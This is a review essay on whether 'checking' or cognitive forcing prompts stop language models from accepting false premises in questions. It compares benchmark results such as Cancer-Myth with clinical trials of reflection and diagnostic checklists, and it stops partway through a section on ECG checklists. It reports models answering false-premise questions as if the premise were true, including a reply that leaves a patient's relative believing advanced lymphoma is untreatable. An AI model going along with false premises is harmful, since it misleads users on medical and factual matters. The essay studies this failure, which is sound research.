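# Can cognitive forcing prompts durably stop language models from accepting false premises?

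## False premises, checking prompts and the clinical idea behind them

A false premise is an untrue assumption that a question takes for granted, as in "How many people live in London, the capital of France?" If a language model replies that London has about nine million inhabitants and doesn't correct the error, it shows premise acceptance, which means answering a question as if its false or unsupported premise were true. The model could instead point out that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, and perhaps still give the population.

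A model does little harm by accepting a false premise about London, but the same habit matters more when someone asks how to live with a cancer they wrongly believe is untreatable. One remedy is a checking prompt, an instruction to examine a question's premises before answering it. It requires no retraining, only a sentence or two of text. These prompts are also called "verify-first" or "cognitive forcing" prompts. The second name comes from emergency medicine, where doctors have been hearing similar advice for more than twenty years.

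### Why counting objections is not enough

A model's contest rate is the share of false-premise questions in which it disputes the premise. A high contest rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, because a model that answered every question with "your assumption is false" would score 100%. It would also dispute the true premise of "How many people live in London, the capital of the United Kingdom?"

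The contest rate therefore needs to be read alongside the false-challenge rate, which is the share of sound questions whose premise the model wrongly disputes. A model that objects to everything scores 100% on both. Real models tend to object too little. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model answered as if the premise were true on 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, and it refused 0.7% of 150 sound questions.

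How much each rate matters depends on how common false premises are. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found false premises in about 13. Earlier estimates for naturally occurring questions were 21% and 25%, and the share is probably higher where laypeople ask about medicine or law. At 13%, a model that objected to every question would wrongly correct 87 users in a hundred, while one that never objected would miss only 13 false premises.

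When 13 of every hundred questions contain a false premise, even a checker that looks decent can be wrong in nearly half of its objections. Suppose it contests 75% of false premises and wrongly challenges 10% of sound ones. In a hundred questions, it makes about ten justified objections (13 × 0.75) and about nine mistaken ones (87 × 0.10).

The contest rate can also rise for two different reasons. Suppose the model gives each question a level of suspicion and objects when that level passes a threshold. If false premises come to look more suspicious relative to sound ones, the model's discrimination has improved, meaning that it is better at telling the two apart, regardless of how readily it objects in general. If only the threshold drops, the model objects more often to false and sound premises alike, a change called a threshold shift, and its discrimination stays the same. A benchmark made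 up entirely of false-premise questions cannot distinguish a threshold shift from better discrimination.

### What a checking prompt looks like

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, used one of the simplest checking prompts. The ordinary prompt is just a request for an answer. The checking version adds an instruction next to the question, in the user's message, that "if the question contains a false assumption", the model should "briefly point out what is wrong with it instead of answering".

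A developer can also put the instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. In one system prompt template they tested, Wang and colleagues instructed the model to "first identify if there are any errors or harmful information" in the request. If the model finds errors, it should reject the request and point them out; otherwise it should do as the user asks. The system prompt applies to every question, and in a chat product the user normally never sees it.

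The remaining option is to check for false assumptions in a separate first step. In one method from the same study, the model is first asked whether the question contains any, yes or no. If it answers no, it then answers the question under an ordinary prompt. If it answers yes, the next prompt states as a fact that the question contains at least one false assumption and asks the model to explain it, so a mistaken yes leaves the model almost no chance to correct the error. More elaborate pipelines have the model list every presupposition and fact-check each one before it answers.

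Where a checking prompt is placed affects how strongly it forces a check. A model can fail to follow an instruction in a system prompt or user message, but a separate first step happens every time because the surrounding program runs it.

### The idea from emergency medicine

The phrase "cognitive forcing" goes back to Pat Croskerry's 2003 paper for emergency doctors, *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*. Croskerry argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in the emergency department, and that doctors could prevent a great many of them. The summary of the paper on UMEM Educational Pearls, an emergency medicine teaching site, gives the classic example of mistaking an injury inside the skull for intoxication. The patient is confused and smells of alcohol, so the doctor immediately assumes the patient is drunk and doesn't order a scan.

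Croskerry's remedy was the cognitive forcing strategy, a rule that makes a clinician stop and look for a particular kind of error before deciding. For the patient who smells of drink, the rule might be always to consider a head injury before blaming alcohol for confusion. Croskerry described universal, generic and specific strategies, and the specific ones were a formal response to known pitfalls like this. Clinicians would develop the strategies through metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking.

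The paper also claimed that teaching this approach could "inoculate" doctors against diagnostic error. The word implies a durable effect, since an inoculation is supposed to last. In people, a durable effect persists over time and on new tasks, while in a model it must persist across later turns of a conversation, new wordings, new kinds of premise and new model versions.

Ten years later, Croskerry and colleagues (2013) still called debiasing an essential clinical skill, but they also described the obstacles to it, many of which are themselves biases. They gave particular weight to forcing functions. In engineering, a forcing function is a constraint that blocks the next step until someone completes the previous one, like a car that will not shift out of park until the driver presses the brake. A rule that a doctor has to remember is much weaker. By the same standard, a checking prompt in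 the system prompt is closer to a reminder, and only the separate first step is a forcing function.

Medical educators have used several related methods. In guided reflection, a clinician follows a set procedure to list the evidence for and against a first diagnosis and its alternatives. A process checklist gives thinking steps, such as "consider the opposite", and adds no facts about the case. A content checklist gives subject knowledge, such as the possible causes of breathlessness. Many trials of these methods have found no significant effect.

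### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Whether any of this should work depends on why doctors get diagnoses wrong, which researchers disagree about. The usual starting point is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, analytical thinking (System 2). Experienced doctors using System 1 think of a diagnosis almost instantly, whereas System 2 involves working through the case by rules. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) identifies two readings of the theory in the literature.

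According to the bias account, most errors start as shortcuts in fast thinking, and slow thinking can catch them. In availability bias, a standard example, a doctor settles on a disease because it comes easily to mind. According to the knowledge account, fast and slow thinking draw on the same knowledge, and errors come mostly from gaps in it. A doctor who has never learned that heart attacks can cause jaw pain gains little from pausing to reconsider a patient's jaw pain.

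Retrospective studies seem to favour the bias account. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* cites an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals. The investigators attributed only about 3% of the errors to deficient knowledge and the vast majority to flaws in reasoning, such as overrating a clinical finding. In one case, a doctor diagnosed sepsis in a patient who had a bone marrow disorder and a high but stable white cell count.

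It is unclear whether that was a flaw in reasoning. The doctor may have known what the disorder does to white cells and failed to think of it, or may never have known, and the medical record could look much the same either way. The other camp similarly argues that reviewers have great difficulty identifying biases after the fact, so studies of this kind may undercount missing knowledge.

Pelaccia and colleagues argue against the bias account, and conclude that research on diagnostic reasoning does not support teaching trainees to correct their biases with slow thinking. They also concede that emergency medicine has not explored teaching methods based on the knowledge account. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, states that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree, and that debiasing alone has brought inconsistent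 benefit. This middle position is probably the safest, if only because a single error can easily involve both a bias and a knowledge gap.

The analogy with language models is loose, because a model may not contain anything like two systems. But we can still ask whether a model that accepts a false premise has learned the fact that contradicts it.

The bias account fits if the model has the fact about London available but its ordinary way of answering fails to use it. A checking prompt should then raise the contest rate and leave the false-challenge rate roughly unchanged. If the model lacks the fact, the knowledge account fits. An instruction to check supplies no facts, so the prompt should either change nothing or make the model more likely to challenge sound and false premises alike, which is a threshold shift. Both accounts could hold for one model, with the bias account true of European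 capitals and the knowledge account true of rare drug interactions.

Some evidence suggests that models accept premises they could reject. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a test of Minerva-7B, a small language model, on 25 facts, each paired with a matching falsehood. When a question presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, as the London question does, the falsehood persisted in 18 of 25 cases. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, it persisted in 3. Because the facts were the same both times, lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap.

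*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap using mathematics problems with planted errors. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini reported the flaw in 4.0% of problems when the prompt didn't ask it to check, and in 74.2% when the prompt did. This seems to strongly support the bias account, but the test was a favourable one. Many of the flaws were contradictions within the problem (10% of a library's books are in German, and a line later 20% are), so spotting them took no outside knowledge. Li and colleagues also added the checking instruction only to flawed problems, so their figures cannot show how often it would have made o4-mini object to a sound one.

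### How often models accept false premises

The best-known recent figure comes from *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The researchers started with 994 common myths about cancer treatment and had language models write patient questions that assume the myths are true. They kept the questions whose premise GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro or Claude-3.5-Sonnet failed to correct. Cancer physicians reviewed 888 of these and approved 585.

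In one of them, the writer's 70-year-old mother has just learned she has lymphoma. Her companions have told her that she will get no treatment because the disease is advanced, and the writer asks what to expect. The model's reply in the paper is sympathetic and well organised, and describes palliative care and hospice, but does not mention that advanced lymphoma is treatable and in some cases curable.

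Zhu and colleagues tested 17 models without warning them about false premises, and none fully corrected more than 43% of the premises. The table gives the published rates for individual models. The 17 also included GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

| Model | False premises fully corrected |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 41.4% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 40.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 27.2% |
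| Gemma-2 (27B) | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 7.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 6.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1 (70B) | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 5.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8B) | 4.8% |

The questions are in the set because they fooled a model, so 43% is not an estimate of how models treat the average patient. GPT-4o's score is especially hard to interpret because about half of the candidate questions (868 of 1,692) came from the run that targeted it. GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet were not used to select questions, so their failures are more informative. The scoring is also strict, because a partial correction counts as a failure. The physicians sometimes disagreed about the false premise; all three agreed on 83% of a sample of 90 questions.

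The paper includes a second set of 150 questions that the physicians judged to contain no false premise. With no warning in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro handled 96% of these correctly, a false-challenge rate of about 4%. A model that misses more than half of the false premises and raises few false alarms seems ideal for a checking prompt, but the one Zhu and colleagues tried raised both rates. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released new models, so the 43% ceiling applies to the models of 2025.

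## Trials of reflection and forcing strategies in clinicians

Guided reflection is broader than a cognitive forcing strategy, because it takes the doctor back through the whole case, whatever the error might be. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, set out the usual steps:

1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. Go back to the case and list the findings that support this diagnosis.
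3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be there if the diagnosis is right, but are missing.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, then do the same for a third.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose a final one.

Suppose a patient has a cough and a fever, and the doctor first diagnoses pneumonia. Both findings support that diagnosis, but the patient has also been ill for weeks, is coughing up foul-smelling sputum, and has not improved on antibiotics as expected, all of which count against it. A lung abscess explains the whole case better, so the doctor ranks it first.

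The main trials used written cases of this kind, with correct answers set in advance. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) points out that researchers have studied clinicians' thinking mainly in experiments and simulations, so the results may not carry over to a busy ward.

### Training students to look for a second diagnosis

*The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error* (Sherbino, Yip and colleagues, 2011) reports the first experiment on teaching forcing strategies, a pilot with 56 senior medical students on an emergency medicine rotation. The researchers tested 47 of them immediately after training and the other nine two weeks later, and concluded that the students applied and retained the strategies poorly. The pilot had no adequate control group, and nine students are too few to show much about retention.

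A larger trial followed at McMaster University in Canada. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave final-year students a 90-minute seminar on availability bias and search satisficing (when a doctor stops looking after finding one diagnosis and misses a second). The students learned to monitor their decisions, name the bias that might be affecting them and counter it, and they practised on example cases.

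More than three weeks later, the students' end-of-rotation exam included six test cases. Two had two correct diagnoses, such as a hand x-ray showing both a broken bone and a dislocated finger joint. Two had an uncommon diagnosis that was easy to mistake for a common one. The last two each had only one diagnosis, to identify students who had started to diagnose second problems that weren't there.

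| Outcome | Trained (145 students) | Controls (46 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named it correctly, among those who searched | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis that did not exist | 64% | 77% |
| Identified the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The cases with only one diagnosis correspond to questions without false premises in a test of a language model. Neither group could distinguish them from the cases with two diagnoses, and students reported a second diagnosis at least as often when there was none as when there was one. The seminar didn't detectably improve students' ability to tell the cases apart, nor did it make them more likely to report second diagnoses in general.

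The trial has serious weaknesses, though. Sherbino and colleagues did not randomise the students. They trained eight consecutive rotation groups and used the next three as controls, until a curriculum change stopped recruitment. With only 46 controls, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the true difference in searching could be anywhere from 13 points in the controls' favour to 21 points in the trained students' favour. The groups may also have differed from the start, since 77% of the trained students identified the diagnosis in cases that had only one, against 55% of the controls.

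Forgetting over three weeks probably doesn't fully explain why a single seminar didn't help, because the pilot found no effect even when students took the test straight away.

At least one trial of similar teaching had a positive result. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) cites a quasi-experiment by Chew and colleagues on final-year medical students, using five cases with common biases built in. Students who had learned about biases and debiasing did significantly better than controls. Quasi-experiments normally lack random allocation, which was also the main weakness of the McMaster trial, so this result isn't strong enough to outweigh the McMaster one.

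### The SLOW mnemonic

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomised participants to test the mnemonic SLOW, which stands for "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". Participants worked through ten online cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. After each case, the intervention group had to complete an on-screen checklist based on the mnemonic before the program would let them continue. The checklist was therefore a forcing function in the engineering sense, and it didn't rely on participants' memory.

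SLOW made no measurable difference to accuracy. The SLOW group got a mean of 2.8 out of ten cases right, and the control group 3.1. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases with SLOW to 0.45 more.

O'Sullivan and Schofield analysed fewer than half of the roughly 168 participants they had planned for, but their result still excludes the effect they hoped to find. A null result from a small sample is usually hard to interpret because the interval is wide enough to include both no effect and the hoped-for effect. Here, they had hoped for an improvement of 10%, or one extra case in ten, and the interval's upper limit is 0.45 cases. They may instead have meant a tenth of the five cases they expected people to solve, but the interval also excludes that half a case, though narrowly.

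The dropout is a bigger problem, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance. About three-quarters of the 300 recruits gave too few usable answers to count, and most of these left after one or two questions. Those who stayed were presumably more patient, and patient doctors may have the least need of a reminder to slow down. The published counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports 76 participants in the results, 74 in a table (37 per group), and 78 in the discussion. It also reports 244 exclusions, which would leave 56 participants, but the reported dropout rate of 74.6% fits 76, so 244 is probably a slip for 224. None of this is likely to hide a large benefit, but it lowers confidence in the data.

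It is also doubtful whether the tool made anyone reflect. The SLOW group spent 1,472 seconds on the ten cases and the control group 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds a case that was not statistically significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants "simply rapidly clicked through the options", which is possible because a forcing function can make doctors tick a box without making them think.

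Users still liked the tool. In a separate set of interviews, 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital thought aloud while solving the cases, three-quarters of them with the tool. Those who used it felt that it made them more accurate and thoughtful, though the interviewer already knew some of the participants, which may have encouraged kind answers. Some participants also made safer plans for the patient without improving the diagnosis, a benefit that the trial's scoring would have missed. Still, users' impressions of the tool did not match the trial's scores, which is a good reason not to judge such tools by user feedback.

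### Diagnoses corrected and diagnoses spoiled

A doctor who reconsiders can correct a wrong diagnosis or abandon a right one. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, counted both kinds of change. They randomly assigned 186 students to three groups and gave each student four cases. The control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other two groups filled in a guided reflection table, in which one group listed two alternative diagnoses and the other listed six.

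| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Reflection, two alternatives | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Reflection, six alternatives | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

The differences in final accuracy were not significant. Reflection's better result in the last column is to be expected, because a student who names three diagnoses has a better chance of including the right one than a student who names one. The gap between the last two columns is more revealing, because it shows that in more than a quarter of cases, students who reflected wrote down the correct diagnosis and then chose another.

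Students who reflected turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one 30 times, and a right one into a wrong one 40 times. A 30–40 split could easily arise by chance, so it isn't good evidence that reflection does harm. But if reflection had improved the students' judgement, corrections should have clearly outnumbered the spoiled diagnoses. (The counts don't quite match the averages. In the long version there were 14 changes each way, which should have left accuracy where it was, yet it fell from 0.45 to 0.41. Perhaps the two calculations used slightly different sets of answers.)

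Qualified doctors did better in a trial of a less structured procedure. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) asked 47 residents (doctors in specialist training) to diagnose 16 cases quickly. They then asked the residents to go through the cases again and reconsider all the evidence, without telling them how to reflect. The residents could keep or change each diagnosis.

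The residents changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses. Sixteen of the changes produced a fully correct diagnosis and three replaced a fully correct diagnosis with a worse one, which raised the share of fully correct diagnoses from 41% to 43%. The residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong, because the diagnoses they changed had scored 0.64 out of 2 on average, against 1.25 for those they kept. But 420 of the 436 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right at first were still not fully correct at the end. The residents spent only 17 seconds a case on the second look, compared with 97 on the first.

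The residents rarely changed their minds, and mostly for the better, while Lambe's students did so more often and improved their answers only about half the time. One likely reason is that the residents knew more medicine. Another is that nobody made them write down alternative diagnoses for cases they had already got right.

### Trials in which reflection helped

Most of the encouraging results come from Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their colleagues. In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) had 42 residents in Brazil diagnose 16 cases, some by pattern recognition and others by guided reflection. Reflection had no significant effect overall. It improved accuracy on complex cases and made no difference on simple ones, but the statistical support for this contrast is modest (F = 4.48, just past the usual threshold). Reflection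 is also slow, taking five to seven minutes per case in two trials of this kind.

The group then tested whether reflection could undo a bias it had induced. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They next diagnosed eight new cases quickly, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had different diagnoses. Availability bias would lead the residents to give those four cases the diagnoses they had just seen. Finally, they diagnosed the four cases again with guided reflection.

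Second-year residents showed the bias, scoring 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others. Reflection raised their score on the lookalikes to 2.03, recovering most of the loss. First-year residents showed no such bias and did better on the lookalikes than on the other cases (2.03 against 1.42). Reflection raised their score on the lookalikes too, to 2.31.

First-years also improved when they reflected, although they had no availability bias to remove. Either reflection helped them in some other way, or a second attempt is useful in itself. The trial can't separate these explanations because every resident reflected on the lookalikes and no one simply tried them again. The residents didn't reflect on the other four cases, so the trial doesn't show how many correct diagnoses reflection might have spoiled there. In an editorial on the trial, quoted in Reuters Health's *More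 seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Stephen Pauker and John Wong objected that the researchers hadn't accounted for the time reflection takes. They thought reflection had to be selective to be practical, and that nobody had shown how to tell when a mental shortcut becomes a bias.

A related trial, *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), used Wikipedia to induce the bias. The 38 residents read the entry for one of two diseases and, six hours later, diagnosed a set of cases in what seemed to be an unrelated study. Their accuracy was 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other. According to Kuhn and colleagues, reflection improved accuracy under these conditions too.

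However, Mamede's method does not reliably induce availability bias. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) used it on 117 residents, more than three times as many as in the 2010 trial, and found no significant bias. This doesn't refute the finding that reflection improved scores on the lookalikes, but it makes it less certain that reflection corrected availability bias in the 2010 trial.

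The trial closest to the problem of false premises tested how doctors handle a diagnosis suggested in a referral letter, which works much like a premise and may be wrong. *From Classroom to Clinic* (2025), a review of teaching methods in orthopaedics, describes a study in which 79 third-year residents worked on written cases. They confirmed a misleading referral diagnosis in 17.6% of cases with reflection and 25.9% without. When the suggested diagnosis was correct, their accuracy was 62.0% with reflection and 49.1% without. Reflection seems to have helped the residents tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, since merely becoming more suspicious of referral letters should have lowered their accuracy when the letter was right. This is perhaps the most encouraging clinical result for anyone designing a checking prompt.

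In *Think Twice*, the largest of the group's trials of reflection described here, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020) tested which part of the procedure makes it effective. They gave eight difficult cases to 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. Each physician wrote a quick diagnosis, then returned to the case before giving a final one. One group reviewed the case without instructions, and the others had to list evidence for the first diagnosis, evidence against it, or both.

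| What the physicians did on returning | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Listed evidence for the diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Listed evidence against it | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Listed both | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| All physicians | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Accuracy rose significantly overall, by about four percentage points, and physicians spent a little under two minutes more on each case. The type of instruction made no significant difference, although Mamede and her colleagues had expected listing evidence against the diagnosis to help most, as the idea behind "consider the opposite" would suggest. The group with no instructions gained the least, and with only about 40 physicians in each group, the trial could have missed a modest advantage for listing evidence. But it does not support the idea that doctors benefit specifically from listing evidence against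 their own diagnosis.

### Why the trials disagree

The results are easier to compare on a common scale. Several of the figures below are conversions from the published scores.

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherbino and colleagues, uncommon diagnoses | Students | Untrained students | About 0 |
| O'Sullivan and Schofield | Mostly doctors | Doctors without SLOW | −3 |
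| Lambe and colleagues | Students | First impressions of other students | −5 and −6 |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Residents | Their own first answers | +2 |
| Mamede and colleagues, *Think Twice* | Physicians | Their own first answers | +4 |
| *Effect of availability bias*, first-years | Residents | Their own first answers | +7 |
| *Effect of availability bias*, second-years | Residents | Their own first answers, after a planted bias | +12 |

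Some of the disagreement is probably statistical. A trial that compares doctors with their own earlier answers can detect a gain of two or four points, because differences in ability between people cancel out. Gains that small are usually missed when a trial compares separate groups. The SLOW interval includes gains of up to 4.5 points, and by a rough calculation Lambe's trial can't rule out a gain of about four. Every null result in the table is therefore compatible with a small benefit. Comparing doctors with their own first answers can also exaggerate the benefit of reflection, because researchers usually ask them to give those answers quickly.

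This can't be the full explanation, since Lambe's students also lost accuracy compared with their own first answers. Sherbino and Lambe both suggested that their participants were too inexperienced to benefit. Students tend to reason slowly and analytically already, so they may make few of the fast, intuitive errors that reflection is meant to catch. The results in the table broadly fit this explanation, with gains for residents and physicians and none for students. But only two of the 74 people in O'Sullivan and Schofield's table of participants were students, and SLOW didn't help the group as a whole.

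The difficulty of the cases explains less about whether reflection helps than the 2008 trial might suggest. Students got fewer than half of Lambe's cases right, and participants in the SLOW trial solved only about three in ten, yet neither trial found a benefit. Lambe and colleagues argue that their cases were difficult but not complex, because no patient had a second disease. That may be true, but it is easy to redescribe cases this way after seeing the results. It seems more useful to ask whether a case is hard because a salient detail misleads the doctor or because the doctor lacks the knowledge to solve it. A second look can correct only the first kind of error.

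Mamede and Schmidt (2017) favour a different explanation, based on when and how doctors reflect. In *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, they sorted 31 empirical studies and found the clearest benefit where doctors checked an existing diagnosis against the evidence in the case. General instructions to be careful throughout had mixed results. In one such trial cited in *Think Twice*, doctors told to be careful and reflective were no more accurate than doctors told to be quick. In another, doctors who summarised the case and listed alternatives before settling on a diagnosis did no better than those who went with the first plausible idea. Monteiro and colleagues add that a warning about extremely difficult cases once raised accuracy, but the researchers couldn't repeat the effect with new cases.

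Two experiments with students reading electrocardiograms support the distinction. Students who listed all the features before naming a diagnosis did no better than those who diagnosed by resemblance to earlier examples. Students who diagnosed by resemblance and then checked the diagnosis against a list of features did better than both groups. Listing features without a diagnosis in mind seems to mislead people, since the students who did so noted more features that pointed to wrong diagnoses.

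Two trials provide contrary evidence. Lambe's students followed the full procedure, including the return to the case, and gained nothing. Monteiro and colleagues randomly assigned half their residents to see the full case on the second look and the other half to see only the main complaint and a photograph. Residents with the full case changed more diagnoses but were no more accurate. The review is also a narrative one, written by two researchers who ran many of the positive trials and chose the review's categories after the results were out.

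Reflection may need a return to the evidence to work, but that is not enough. Mamede and colleagues say in *Think Twice* that the doctor must also know enough to see what the evidence means. This would explain why residents mostly changed their diagnoses for the better and students did not. It also fits the heart-tracing experiment, where the experimenters gave students practice on the relevant diseases and a list of features to check.

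The group later tested the role of knowledge directly. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho, de Faria and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, write that earlier attempts to protect doctors by improving their reasoning "have largely failed". They instead taught 91 Brazilian residents to tell similar diseases apart. Each resident practised on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, comparing the possible diagnoses and receiving feedback. A week later, the researchers tried to bias the residents towards a particular disease, then gave them similar-looking cases with other diagnoses. Residents who had not practised on the relevant diseases were twice as likely to give the diagnosis suggested by the bias, and their accuracy was 40% lower. The trial didn't compare this training with guided reflection, so it can't show which works better.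 But the protection lasted at least a week and extended to new cases without anyone reminding the residents to reflect.

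## Trials of diagnostic checklists

The Brazilian residents who resisted availability bias had first practised telling similar diseases apart. A content checklist also gives doctors knowledge, but it takes only a minute to read and little training to use. Researchers have tested both content and process checklists, sometimes side by side, so these trials test fairly directly whether doctors need more facts or better thinking steps.

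In a 2020 brief, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) noted that checklists had already helped to prevent hospital infections and surgical errors. A surgical checklist makes sure that a team carries out steps it has already agreed on, such as counting the swabs, but a doctor making a diagnosis can take every agreed step and still not think of the right disease. AHRQ calls a failure to carry out an agreed step an error of execution, and a failure to think of the right disease an error of planning. It leaves open whether anyone can build a diagnostic checklist that deals with errors of execution.

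### What is on the checklists

Process checklists use general questions that apply whether a patient has a rash or chest pain. A typical one is "What else can it be?" The SLOW mnemonic is a process checklist, and so is a debiasing checklist for electrocardiograms that includes the question "Was my judgment affected by any cognitive bias?"

Content checklists are specific to a complaint or a test. Some list possible diagnoses, such as 17 diseases that can make a patient breathless. Others list features to examine, such as the rate and rhythm on a heart tracing, and the doctor must interpret them. Researchers usually group the two kinds together, although a list of diagnoses reveals much more about the answer than a list of features does.

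### An experiment that separated steps from facts

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested a thinking step with and without added facts. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, 90 fourth-year medical students each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Each case began with a 30-second video of an actor struggling to breathe. The student then chose from 30 tests, interpreted results such as a chest X-ray or a recording of heart sounds, entered a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 10 to 100.

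The researchers randomly assigned the students to three sets of instructions. The 30 controls only had to give a final diagnosis. Another 31 got a prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before choosing. The remaining 29 got the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses. This list contained the right diagnosis for only three of the six cases, and the students knew that it might be incomplete.

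| Condition | Student wrote down the right diagnosis | Final diagnosis correct | Mean confidence | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Not recorded | 0.49 | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 0.69 | 0.53 | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt, plus a list with the right diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.75 | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Prompt, plus a list without it | 0.66 | 0.43 | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

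Only the list with the right diagnosis made a significant difference to accuracy. The prompt alone raised accuracy by four percentage points (95% confidence interval −5 to 14). Kämmer and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect large effects, so the prompt may still have a modest benefit. The students may also have been doing what the prompt required anyway. They wrote down fewer than four diagnoses per case on average, about as many as people in earlier studies considered without a prompt.

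The students with a list also had the prompt, so comparing them with the prompt-only group shows what the facts added. Accuracy rose by 22 points when the list included the right diagnosis, and the share of cases in which students wrote that diagnosis down rose by 20 points. So the list seems to have worked by getting students to write down the right diagnosis, not by making them better at choosing among the diagnoses they had written down. With the prompt alone, students wrote down the right diagnosis but chose another in at least 16% of cases, much as Lambe's students did.

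This looks like a win for the knowledge account, but the list can't have taught anyone much medicine. A bare name like "ventricular tachycardia" is useful only to a student who already knows roughly what it looks like on a tracing. More likely, the list reminded students of diseases they had learned about and failed to think of. A general instruction to consider alternatives didn't bring those diseases to mind, whereas seeing the name did. (The counterpart for a language model is retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt.)

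The results for the list without the correct diagnosis are more worrying. Students who used it were six points less accurate than the controls, though this difference could easily be due to chance. They wrote down the right diagnosis about as often as the prompt-only group but chose it as their final answer less often (0.43 against 0.53). Perhaps they gave extra weight to the diseases on the list, but this is a guess, since the condition had only 87 cases.

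Confidence rose with either list, by about ten points after adjustment for case difficulty. Students whose list lacked the answer became more confident without becoming more accurate. Kämmer and colleagues also compared each student's confidence in right and wrong answers to see whether the lists affected how well students could tell the two apart. They found no significant difference, but six cases per student is very little data.

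On the averages in the table, a checklist would do better than no aid if it included the right diagnosis in roughly one case in five. This estimate probably favors checklists too much, because a real list will mostly leave out rare diseases, which doctors already tend to miss, and the Berlin cases were all typical presentations. Still, the averages suggest that an imperfect list can be worth having, at least for students, provided that someone watches for the overconfidence.

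### Two checklists for reading heart tracings

Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) compared the two types directly in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*. They recruited 40 first-year residents and 21 experienced cardiology trainees in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands, and gave each 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, or heart tracings) with a short note about the patient. The doctors wrote an interpretation of each ECG, then checked it on a new screen.

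The control group was simply told to check carefully. The debiasing group got five questions, including whether they had been comprehensive and what the worst case would be. The content group got six features to check: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischaemia and intervals.

Half of the tracings contained a trap. Five had more than one important abnormality, to catch doctors who stopped at the first. The other five came with a note containing a plausible but wrong diagnosis, which makes them similar to a question with a false premise. In one, a triage nurse was worried that an 84-year-old with an irregular heartbeat had atrial fibrillation, but the tracing showed a normal underlying rhythm with some extra beats. The table gives the mean number of errors per tracing.

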